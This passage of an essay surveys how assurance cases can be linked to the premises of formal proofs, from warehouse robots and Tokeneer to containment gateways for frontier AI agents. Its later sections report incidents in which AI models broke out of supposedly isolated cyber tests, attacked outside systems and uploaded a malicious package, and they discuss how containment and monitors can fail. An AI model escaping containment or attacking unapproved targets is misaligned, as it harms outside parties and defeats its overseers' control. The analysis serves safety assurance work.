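3. One justification lists the premises used in the proof, P1 to P4. Another lists the unused premise, P5.
4. The subgoal is "Given these premises, the robot stops before the obstacle".
5. Further templates split this into "The true gap is at least 0.9 m", which needs P3, and "The robot needs at most 0.867 m", which needs P1, P2 and P4.

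The software finds which hypotheses the proof uses by working from its leaves up to the theorem. A reviewer would therefore learn that the proof never uses the aisle width.

Basir and colleagues had a more pressing reason to track hypotheses, which was to find mistakes in them. Their prover receives one long formula combining general axioms, the engineers' assumptions and facts extracted from the program. Engineers write the axioms and assumptions by hand, and if two of them contradict each other, the prover can prove anything. Basir and colleagues consider such mistakes much more common than bugs in provers. Ordinary proof checking doesn't detect them, but a list of the hypotheses a proof used might. For example, if a proof that the robot stops used two axioms about arithmetic but nothing about the brakes, a reviewer should be suspicious.

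One diagram highlights the assumption that a particular floating-point variable represents an angular velocity. An engineer asserted this separately from the proof, and a reviewer can see where the proof relies on it and check it against the design.

The main drawback is the amount of detail. Basir and colleagues applied the method to part of a spacecraft-style attitude control system, using the prover Muscadet. They found that most practical proofs had too many bookkeeping steps to convert directly. They merged repeated steps and hid routine arithmetic, but described the result as work in progress.

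### Filling in a pattern from a tool's output

In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai object that safety cases usually cite only the result of a formal analysis, as "black-box evidence", so a reviewer can't judge whether that evidence is trustworthy or suits the claim. They describe how a whole verification tool reasons, instead of converting each logical step. They write the tool's reasoning once, as a GSN pattern with blanks, and use a table to match each blank to an item in the tool's output.

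Their example is the autopilot of the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. The informal claim is that the software correctly computes the control variable for the ailerons during descent. The developers restate it in the input language of AutoCert, a tool that analyses source code. AutoCert breaks the formal requirement into properties that must hold at particular places in the code, and keeps dividing them until it reaches verification conditions for a theorem prover. If it can't divide a requirement any further, the pattern requires human inspection.

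AutoCert's output file lists the conditions, the axioms it used and links to the proofs. Denney and Pai's software, AdvoCATE, fills in the pattern from this file and attaches the finished argument below the formal claim. An engineer can then trace the claim about the ailerons down to a single proof.

The automation starts only after a user or an AutoCert file supplies a formal claim to represent the informal requirement. Somebody still has to judge whether the two mean the same thing. Denney and Pai also leave open how to argue that AutoCert itself works.

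### Generating a case from a design

A proof can stay valid while engineers change the system around it. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) addresses this by generating the assurance case from an architectural model, which lists the system's components and the connections between them. The user writes general rules for justifying claims, and Resolute applies them to every relevant component.

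In the main example, the claim is that a drone's motor controller receives messages only from the ground station. The rules trace each connection backwards to check that every command has passed through a decryption component. Using the same rules, Resolute proves the claim for one version of the design but not for another, in which a safety controller can send messages that bypass decryption. For that version, Resolute marks the claim as failed, along with the claims below it on the path to the bypass.

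Gacek and colleagues later applied the rules to the full drone model, which had seven times as many software components. Few rules needed changing, but the real design contained loops in its data flow, which the original rules couldn't handle.

Resolute is less useful for tracing the premises of a proof. Under one of its rules, a process's memory counts as protected if the model names seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, as the operating system. The proofs about seL4 have their own premises, but Resolute checks only the name. It also has no place to record context or assumptions, although Gacek and colleagues say text fields would be easy to add. They stress that a generated case is valid only relative to the user's rules, so experts still have to review those rules.

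A related system, the Evidential Tool Bus, combines results from several analysis tools. It uses timestamps to find analyses older than the current design files and reruns only those.

### Tokeneer: a case that cites theorems

Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues built the SACM metamodel into the theorem prover Isabelle, so developers can write an assurance case in the same software as its proofs (*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, 2020). Developers write claims in ordinary English and insert references to theorems, definitions or other claims. Isabelle checks as they work that each reference points to something of the right type.

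Foster and colleagues tried it on Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure enclave. Tokeneer reads a visitor's card and, if necessary, a fingerprint before it unlocks the door. They formalised its specification, which has 60 state variables, and proved three of its six security requirements. The hardest, SFR1, is that the door unlocks only for a user with valid credentials or an administrator with the role of guard.

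The proof works backwards from an unlocked door. Isabelle calculates every state from which the system could unlock a locked door in one step. Only two operations can do this: the normal one, after a user removes the card, and a guard's override. Foster and colleagues then use invariants, properties that every operation preserves, to show that the credentials were valid in each of those states.

Two of the invariants they needed were apparently missing from the original specification. One is that a station about to admit a user has either a valid authorisation certificate or a valid fingerprint. The other is that an administrator's recorded role matches the role on the card. The original developers had argued for SFR1 less formally and knew that some invariants were missing, but thought adding them would contribute little. A machine-checked proof fails if a condition it needs is not stated,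 whereas an informal argument can rely on a condition that nobody has written down.

The assurance case for SFR1 has four main parts.

| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Tokeneer satisfies SFR1 | the parts below |
| Subclaim | The formal version, FSFR1, holds in every state that satisfies the invariants | a theorem |
| Context | Every operation preserves the invariants | another theorem |
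| Validation claim | FSFR1 correctly expresses SFR1 | none; marked "assumed" |

The case also records who proved FSFR1, when, and with which version of Isabelle. The validation claim is rightly marked "assumed", because no prover can compare a formula with an English sentence. A reviewer can search for the mark and ask who checked that the two match. But the pattern that Foster and colleagues adapted also calls for a claim that the formal model matches the real system, and their code for SFR1 has no such claim. The case therefore shows the doubt about the property from Goodenough and Weinstock's schema, but not the doubt about the model.

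Another requirement, SFR2, is that the door unlocks only at about the times when the user is allowed in. The original documents formalised it using an operation in which the system's internal clock never advances, so a condition on the time could hold trivially. Foster and colleagues noticed this and left SFR2 unproved. If they had missed it, Isabelle would not have flagged a case that cited the trivial theorem.

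### What breaks when a theorem changes?

When one element of an Isabelle/SACM case fails, every element that refers to it fails too. Foster and colleagues suggest using these cascading errors to detect proofs broken by a change to the model.

| Change | Errors in the SFR1 case |
|---|---|
| The proof of FSFR1 fails | in the evidence, its history and its link to the subclaim, but in none of the claims |
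| Somebody deletes the definition of FSFR1 | also in the subclaim, but not in the top claim |
| FSFR1 changes and the new proof succeeds | none |
| Somebody rewrites SFR1 in English | none |
| Tokeneer's door or card reader changes | none |

The errors stop below the top claim because the links refer to a claim's support, but the claim itself doesn't. Isabelle therefore alerts the developers that something is wrong, but doesn't determine which claims have lost their support. The developers would need rules like those of Assurance 2.0 to do that.

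Such rules would also work only if the links were right. In the published code, the link between the top claim and the subclaim appears to run backwards. It has the top claim as the source and the subclaim as the target, although in SACM the source supports the target. Isabelle accepts this because both ends are claims. A program that followed the links up from a failed proof would reach the subclaim but not the top claim. The dates also look wrong. The file containing the proof is dated 28 March 2019, five days before the recorded start of work on defining FSFR1. Isabelle doesn't compare the dates because it treats them as plain text.

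The third row of the table is the most worrying for anyone tracing premises. Suppose the warehouse developers add the limit on obstacle speed to the stopping theorem, keep its name and prove it again. Every reference still works, and Isabelle reports no errors. A reviewer who follows the link will see the new premise, but the case will contain no claim that somebody now has to enforce a speed limit for forklifts. The developers could prevent this by generating one claim for each hypothesis, as Basir and colleagues' templates would allow, and treating a hypothesis without a matching claim as an error.

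### Assumptions that come with the tool

Copilot is a programming language that NASA uses for runtime monitors, small programs that watch a system and raise an alarm when it breaks a rule. A compiler translates each monitor into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which proves for each monitor that the C code gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. It has found bugs in the compiler, including one that made the C version of a function that returns a number's sign give 1 for zero instead of 0.

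One example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of recent temperatures falls below 18 °C and off when it rises above 21 °C. CopilotVerifier proves 44 goals for it. Users can view each goal with the formula that a solver checked and a description in English, such as that a value in the monitor equals the corresponding value in the C program's memory. Scott and colleagues sketch a GSN case that leads from the overall claim of equivalence down to some of these goals.

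They suggest recording the verifier's own assumptions in the same diagram. These include:

- The functions that respond to an alarm don't overwrite the monitor's memory.
- The verifier's model of compiled C code is accurate.
- The compiler doesn't change the program's behaviour when it optimises the code for use, since the proof covers only an unoptimised version.

None of these is a hypothesis about the thermostat, so a program that copied only the premises stated in a monitor would miss them all. Other assumptions are easier to copy. If a monitor adds 1 to an input, the result could exceed the largest number the computer can store. The user can define as a property that the input never reaches that limit, and tell the verifier to assume it. Because the property has a name and an exact formula, software could turn it directly into a claim that the rest of the safety case must support.

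The GSN case is still a sketch, and Scott and colleagues plan to work with auditors on a format the auditors will accept. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have already used the proofs as evidence for flying Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers also supplied test evidence that the monitors wouldn't crash or use too much time or memory.

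### Is it worth formalising the argument?

All these projects keep at least some of the argument in plain language. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, proposes putting as much of it as possible into logic. He thinks that safety arguments are large but simple, and so suit a theorem prover better than a human reader. He imagines slightly altering a sound case so that it becomes unsound, and asks how confident anyone could be that a reviewer would notice.

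Rushby doesn't try to formalise expert judgement. He represents it with a predicate, good_doc, which means that reviewers have accepted a document. The warehouse case could include:

```
good_doc(brake_tests) IMPLIES braking >= 3
```

When the reviewers accept the brake tests, they add good_doc(brake_tests) as an axiom, and the prover can then use P1. Rushby typed a small published example into the PVS prover, which checked it in seconds and listed the axioms used in the proof. That list includes every document the reviewers must have accepted, so nobody had to work out by hand what the argument depends on. Experts could then focus on whether the documents deserve acceptance. Software could also turn some formal assumptions into runtime monitors.

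In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that these benefits are real. He reviewed 20 papers that proposed formalising assurance arguments or similar ones, including Rushby's and some by Basir, Denney and their colleagues. None gave substantial evidence that formalising helps, or even that it would solve a real problem. He credits only Rushby with openly admitting that the benefit is a hypothesis that needs to be tested by experiment.

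A prover can catch formal fallacies, which are errors in an argument's structure, such as using a conclusion as its own premise. Graydon cites an earlier study that found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments, none of them strictly formal. They included 16 cases of using the wrong reasons and 10 of ambiguous language. He illustrates the problem of ambiguity with a short program with three rules: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and anything that is a bank is next to whatever banks are next to. The program concludes that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river.

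The same confusion could hide the overhanging pallet. The stopping theorem measures the "gap" from the sensor to the obstacle, but the collision claim depends on the gap from the front of the load. If the developers used one symbol for both, the prover would accept the argument even though the robot would still hit the shelf.

Graydon also warns that many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who use assurance cases can't read formal logic. If formalising an argument leads them to make more mistakes than the prover catches, it could make a system less safe. He suggests measuring this by giving people with different backgrounds formal and informal versions of the same argument and comparing their speed and understanding.

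His criticism is strongest against formalising a whole argument, and against diagrams like Basir and colleagues' early ones, whose goals are mostly formulas. It applies less to Isabelle/SACM, where the claims stay in English and only the references are formal. If the developers have already proved a theorem by machine, linking to it takes little work and hides none of the argument from a manager. But none of the projects described here tested whether these links help reviewers find more faults, so the case for linking depends on the software's observable behaviour.

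### What the warehouse developers would gain

Suppose the developers build a linked case in which each hypothesis of the stopping theorem becomes a claim with its own evidence. When a maintenance report puts the braking at 2.5 m/s², the operator can trace P1 to the theorem and then to the claims that rely on it. If the operator raises the speed limit and the developers redo the proof, the links, combined with timestamps like those of the Evidential Tool Bus, would show that the brake tests are older than the new theorem. An engineer would then have to decide whether to repeat the tests, which may still be valid.

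The links wouldn't show whether the robot needs each premise. Software can report that the proof never uses P5, but a premise that the proof does use may be stronger than necessary. Braking of 2.9 m/s², for example, would still cause a false alarm about P1. An automated prover may also use a premise that another proof could do without. To find out which premises are stronger than necessary or not needed at all, the developers would have to weaken or remove them one at a time and look for a new proof or a counterexample. If the prover found neither, the developers still wouldn't know whether that premise could be weakened or removed.

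Software also can't copy an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. The model treats the robot as a point, but the developers made this part of the definition of the robot's position, not a hypothesis such as P1, so a program that lists the theorem's hypotheses will never list "no load sticks out ahead of the sensor". Somebody has to compare the model with a loaded robot and add that condition by hand.

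## Can an AI safety argument be tied to the premises of a proof?

The warehouse developers can find the overhanging pallet by comparing their model with a loaded robot. This comparison is much harder for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models), because it writes software, browses the internet and deals with people. Developers could still tie a frontier system's safety argument to a proof by stating each of the proof's assumptions as a separate claim. No published safety case for a frontier system appears to do this.

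### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues made the best-known proposal for using proofs in this way in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe AI system would come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, in a form that others can audit

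The guarantee can be a probability. Let W be the set of environments that the world model allows, π the AI system and φ the safety specification. The verifier might then prove that

for every environment m in W, the probability that π violates φ in m is at most ε

The stopping theorem has the same form. P1 to P4 allow a range of brakes, delays, range errors and speeds, and the theorem covers every combination of them with ε equal to zero.

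A direct proof about a large neural network would be very hard, because the network has billions of parameters and nobody designed them individually. But π can also stand for the network together with a simple program that limits what the network does. The robot's planner and governor are a small example of this.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts from weak to strong. At the weak end, a verifier might only run tests. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach.

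Existing proofs work best when they have to model only a small part of the world. Anthropic's proofs about compiled libraries, for instance, have all three parts. Their world model is a model of the processor and operating system, and their specification comes from a fuzz harness. They cover ordinary software that an AI system helped to verify. A proof that the AI system itself never causes serious harm would need a mathematical definition of "serious harm" and a world model that included the system's users.

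### Four claims around one proof

Suppose a developer wants to measure how well an AI agent can break into computers. It runs the agent in a closed network of practice machines. A small program, the gateway, controls the only connection to the outside and blocks everything the agent tries to send out. Without proving anything about the agent itself, engineers have proved that, in their model of this network, no message from the agent reaches an outside machine, whatever the agent does.

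The top claim is that the test harms nobody outside it. The theorem supports this claim only if four other claims are true. Three of them address the doubts in Goodenough and Weinstock's schema. The fourth, which Chaki and colleagues added, is a separate claim about the implementation.

| Claim | Defeater | Possible evidence | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model: the gateway is the only way out of the real network | Unless a practice machine has a second connection | Attempts to reach an outside server from every machine | measurement |
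| Specification: if no message gets out, the test harms nobody outside | Unless staff copy the agent's files to other machines | A review by people outside the team | judgement |
| Verifier: the proof checker accepts only valid proofs | Unless the checker has a bug | A second checker, written independently, accepts the same proof | mostly formal |
| Match: the gateway in use is the one the engineers verified | Unless somebody has changed its settings since the proof | A digital fingerprint of the running program and its settings | by computer, if the hardware is trustworthy |

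Only the claim about the verifier is mainly formal. A computer can also compare file fingerprints in seconds, but a match shows only that the files were the same at that moment, and somebody could change a setting an hour later.

The claim about the world model needs measurement because a theorem prover cannot check physical facts such as how the cables are connected. The claim about the specification is the hardest to test, because no calculation can establish that the engineers have thought of every way the agent could harm an outsider. If the agent hides malicious code in a report and an employee opens the report on an office computer, the top claim is false even though the theorem is still true.

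Doubt about these four claims also limits how low a risk the developer can establish with the proof. Suppose ε is one in a million and the developer is 99% confident in each claim. The doubts add up to 4%, so the developer can only conclude that the chance of harm to outsiders is below about 4%. Reducing ε to one in a billion would not noticeably lower that bound.

### When the tests were not isolated

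*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

The failed assumption was that the tests were isolated. In a case with no proof, the defeater "Unless the test environment can reach the internet" would attach to the step from "the model attacks only what it can reach" to "the model attacks only practice machines". In the gateway example, where it attached would depend on what had gone wrong. A wrong setting in the gateway would defeat the claim that the running gateway matches the verified one, while a forgotten second connection would defeat the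 claim about the world model.

The developer could answer the defeater by trying to contact one of its own servers from inside the test environment before every run. That evidence would have a defeater too, since the agent may find a route that the check doesn't try.

Writing this defeater down might not have prevented the incidents. The team might have answered it with an old configuration review, or run the check before somebody changed the settings. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, an isolation assumption that nobody challenged would have counted as true throughout. Hafver and colleagues' stricter condition would have helped more, because it would have required somebody to enforce the isolation or watch for its failure.

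Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A safety argument might have relied on the model's restraint as a second barrier, assuming that a well-behaved model would stop when it recognised a real company's server. But the instructions called the setting a simulation, presumably because their writers believed it was isolated, so the same mistaken belief weakened both barriers. A program that traced the assumptions behind each barrier would have found isolation in both sets, just as the sensor's calibration appeared in the sets for the robot's range and speed.

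OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a different kind of failure. In internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. A connection test before the run could have detected the missing isolation at Anthropic, but probably not the problem at OpenAI, where the isolation existed and the models defeated it.

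According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about security months before the models escaped. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. If the employees had attached their warning to a safety case as a defeater, the top claim would have lost its support on paper, but the executives could still have gone ahead with the tests.

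### Confidence in a cyber misuse case

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A year later, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked how much confidence such an explanation deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0 to an existing template for an inability argument, which tries to show that a system lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. The top of the argument has three claims:

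- C1.1: deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- C2.1: the system would not make attackers who use conventional cyberattacks more capable in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- C2.2: the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

C1.1 depends on the other two. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to assign probabilities to the lowest parts of the argument. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues replaced all the experts with language models and used this version to estimate probabilities for defeaters to the cyber case. They argue that it is easier to reproduce than human judgement and could be more transparent.

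A reproducible estimate can still be wrong. Human experts may disagree because they have worked on different systems, while copies of one model have learned from the same data. If the copies share a false belief about what attackers can do, they will probably agree with each other, and the developer may mistake their agreement for accuracy.

Barrett and colleagues then combined the probabilities for a small fragment with seven components, using Bloomfield and Rushby's two older rules. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment's overall claim, they needed 99.3% in every component under both rules. The arithmetic is simple:

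- sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 = 99.29%
- product: 0.95^(1/7) = 99.27%

A case with 70 components of the same kind would need about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be very hard to reach for claims about the future. They caution that the result depends on the argument's structure, because every component was necessary and they treated the components as independent. Several diverse arguments for one claim could give higher confidence, a possibility that Bloomfield and Rushby's newer formulas allow for.

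Developers could also weaken the claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability of safety that a claim states, P_c, from confidence in the argument for that claim, P_conf. They write the overall belief that the system will be safe as a function of both:

P = f(P_c, P_conf)

They don't specify the function. Multiplying P_c by P_conf is cautious, because it ignores the possibility that the system is safe even though the argument is wrong. A claim of "no cyber risk" sets P_c to 1 but is hard to support. A claim that damage above a stated amount has at most a 1% chance sets P_c to 0.99, and developers may be able to argue for it with more confidence. A guaranteed safe AI proof would include ε in the claim in the same way. In the gateway example, P_c is 0.999999 and P_conf is at least 0.96, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about the argument.

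#### Which doubt should developers investigate first?

Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by four factors:

- how far the defeater could lower confidence in the top claim
- how far it could damage the logic of the argument
- how likely it is that an investigation would confirm it
- how much work the investigation would take

The gateway example shows why the last two matter. Suppose the developer estimates a 10% chance that some practice machine has a second connection, and a scan would take half a day. It estimates a 0.1% chance of a relevant bug in the proof checker, and writing a second checker would take 60 days. Either defeater would remove the proof's support for the top claim. The scan addresses about 12,000 times as much doubt per day of work as the second checker.

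The ranking is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. People who are sure that their tests are isolated will give that doubt a low probability and rank it near the bottom. Barrett and colleagues recognise that developers have blind spots, and recommend that people outside the company act as "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws in the argument.

An outsider might well start with the step from C2.1 and C2.2 to C1.1. C1.1 is about all unacceptable cyber risk from deployment, which would include a conventional attack that the system carries out without anyone asking it to. C2.1 doesn't cover such an attack, because it concerns attackers who use the system. The defeater would be "Unless the system attacks on its own initiative". In the 2026 incidents, models attacked external systems that nobody had chosen as targets, but they did so in tests, which C1.1 doesn't cover because it is about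 deployment.

Those incidents also rule out the inability argument for the models involved, because a model that has compromised another company's systems can clearly cause harm. Their developers need one of the other two arguments that Barrett and colleagues describe. A control argument is that the system could cause harm but something prevents it, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could but won't. Control arguments depend on gateways, access rules and monitors, which are software that engineers can verify. Linking a case to a proof may therefore become more useful as models become more capable.

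### What the positions of 2026 ask developers to record

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York criticise the way AI researchers write safety cases. They object that the template supports C2.2 with evidence alone, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. The omission matters because tests can support "no risk of novel cyberattacks" only if they reveal everything the model can do. Without a written argument, a reviewer has no obvious place in the case to challenge the assumption that they do.

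Their larger criticism is that such cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. They propose identifying hazards and assessing risks from the start of an AI system's development until its retirement. The 2026 incidents support this criticism because the harm occurred during tests, before a case about deployment alone would have applied.

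*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey. It reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring weaknesses. Authors often don't say what level of safety is acceptable. Many don't state how good their evidence has to be or how it connects to the claims. No more than a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

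Lee and colleagues come close to asking for a proof's premises. When a case uses formal verification, they want the verified model to correspond to the implemented system and the assumptions to be traceable. But their classification lists only 14 studies that explicitly use formal methods as evidence, compared with about 40 that use tests and similar observations. The classification also has categories for claims, arguments and evidence, but none for defeaters.

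One of their examples of sound deductive reasoning is that a system without external network access can't leak sensitive data. They add that such reasoning needs stable premises. In the Anthropic incidents, the premise that the system had no external network access was false.

Lee and colleagues' own case study would also benefit from a defeater. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with a language model, GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human and the model were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for two humans. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse. The difference is less than half a tender. One undercutting defeater would be "unless the model and the human agree on the same wrong score."

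OpenAI has moved towards safety cases for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

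The guidelines include a step much like a search for defeaters. Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. After a team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security vulnerability, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected training.

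This last rule gives a doubt consequences outside the document, unlike a cross on a GSN diagram. But the dissenter works for the same company as the training team, and the guidelines in Bu's account don't require each objection to point to a particular claim. If a later fix answers only half of an objection, a reader may not be able to tell which claims are still in doubt. Bu's account mentions alignment training, isolation and monitoring as the technical subjects of the case, but it doesn't mention proofs.

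By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes changes to isolation. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Isolation is now a condition that OpenAI enforces and tests, as a good answer to the defeater would require.

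In work on frontier AI, defeaters appear in Barrett and colleagues' study, in the external review of DeepMind's scheming case and, under another name, in OpenAI's procedure. Lee and colleagues ask for proof premises as a mark of good evidence, but these rarely appear in frontier AI work, and developers have no published frontier case to copy.

### Can anyone model an open environment?

This matters only if somebody can write a good enough world model. That seems feasible for a network of practice machines but doubtful for an assistant with millions of users. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities after training, that its behaviour changes with its prompts and tools, and that an outside supplier may update it without telling the organisation using it. Any of these could make a world model out of date.

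A proof that an assistant never helps anyone build a weapon would need a world model that describes what people do with the assistant's answers, and a specification that defines "help". Developers who doubted that world model would learn more from testing the assistant and watching how people use it than from the proof.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a world model doesn't need to predict the world, as long as the real environment is among the possibilities it allows. The gateway's model lets the agent send any message at any time, so nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour. But the more possibilities a model allows, the fewer useful properties hold in all of them. If the model lets the agent persuade an employee to open the gateway, the engineers can no longer prove that nothing gets out. They would have to add the premise that no employee opens it during a test. The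 proof couldn't support that premise, but the case would now state it, and the company could require two people to approve any change.

Unlike a wet floor in the warehouse, which is there whether or not a robot has weak brakes, an agent that is trying to break into computers actively searches for connections. Suppose each of 100 practice machines independently has a 1% chance of a forgotten link to the internet. The chance that at least one has such a link is 63%, and an agent that scans the whole network will probably find it. Measuring how often ordinary traffic escapes would therefore make the containment look much safer than it is. OpenAI's use of its strongest models to attack the containment is a better test, but a model from the next training run may find a route that its predecessors missed.

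A proof could also make people too confident. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. An executive who sees the word "proved" near the top of a diagram might stop asking about the network. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence to executives visually, and that display should put the four linking claims and their open defeaters next to the theorem.

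The objection is convincing for claims about everything an AI system might do in the world, where a theorem would add little to the evidence from tests and monitoring. It is much weaker for boundaries that engineers build themselves, such as a gateway or the access controls on a model's files, because proofs about these boundaries rest on few premises, and engineers can measure most of them. For example, if a connection check reaches an outside server, isolation has failed. An operator whose safety case is linked to the proof's premises can then find every test that relies on isolation and stop those tests first.
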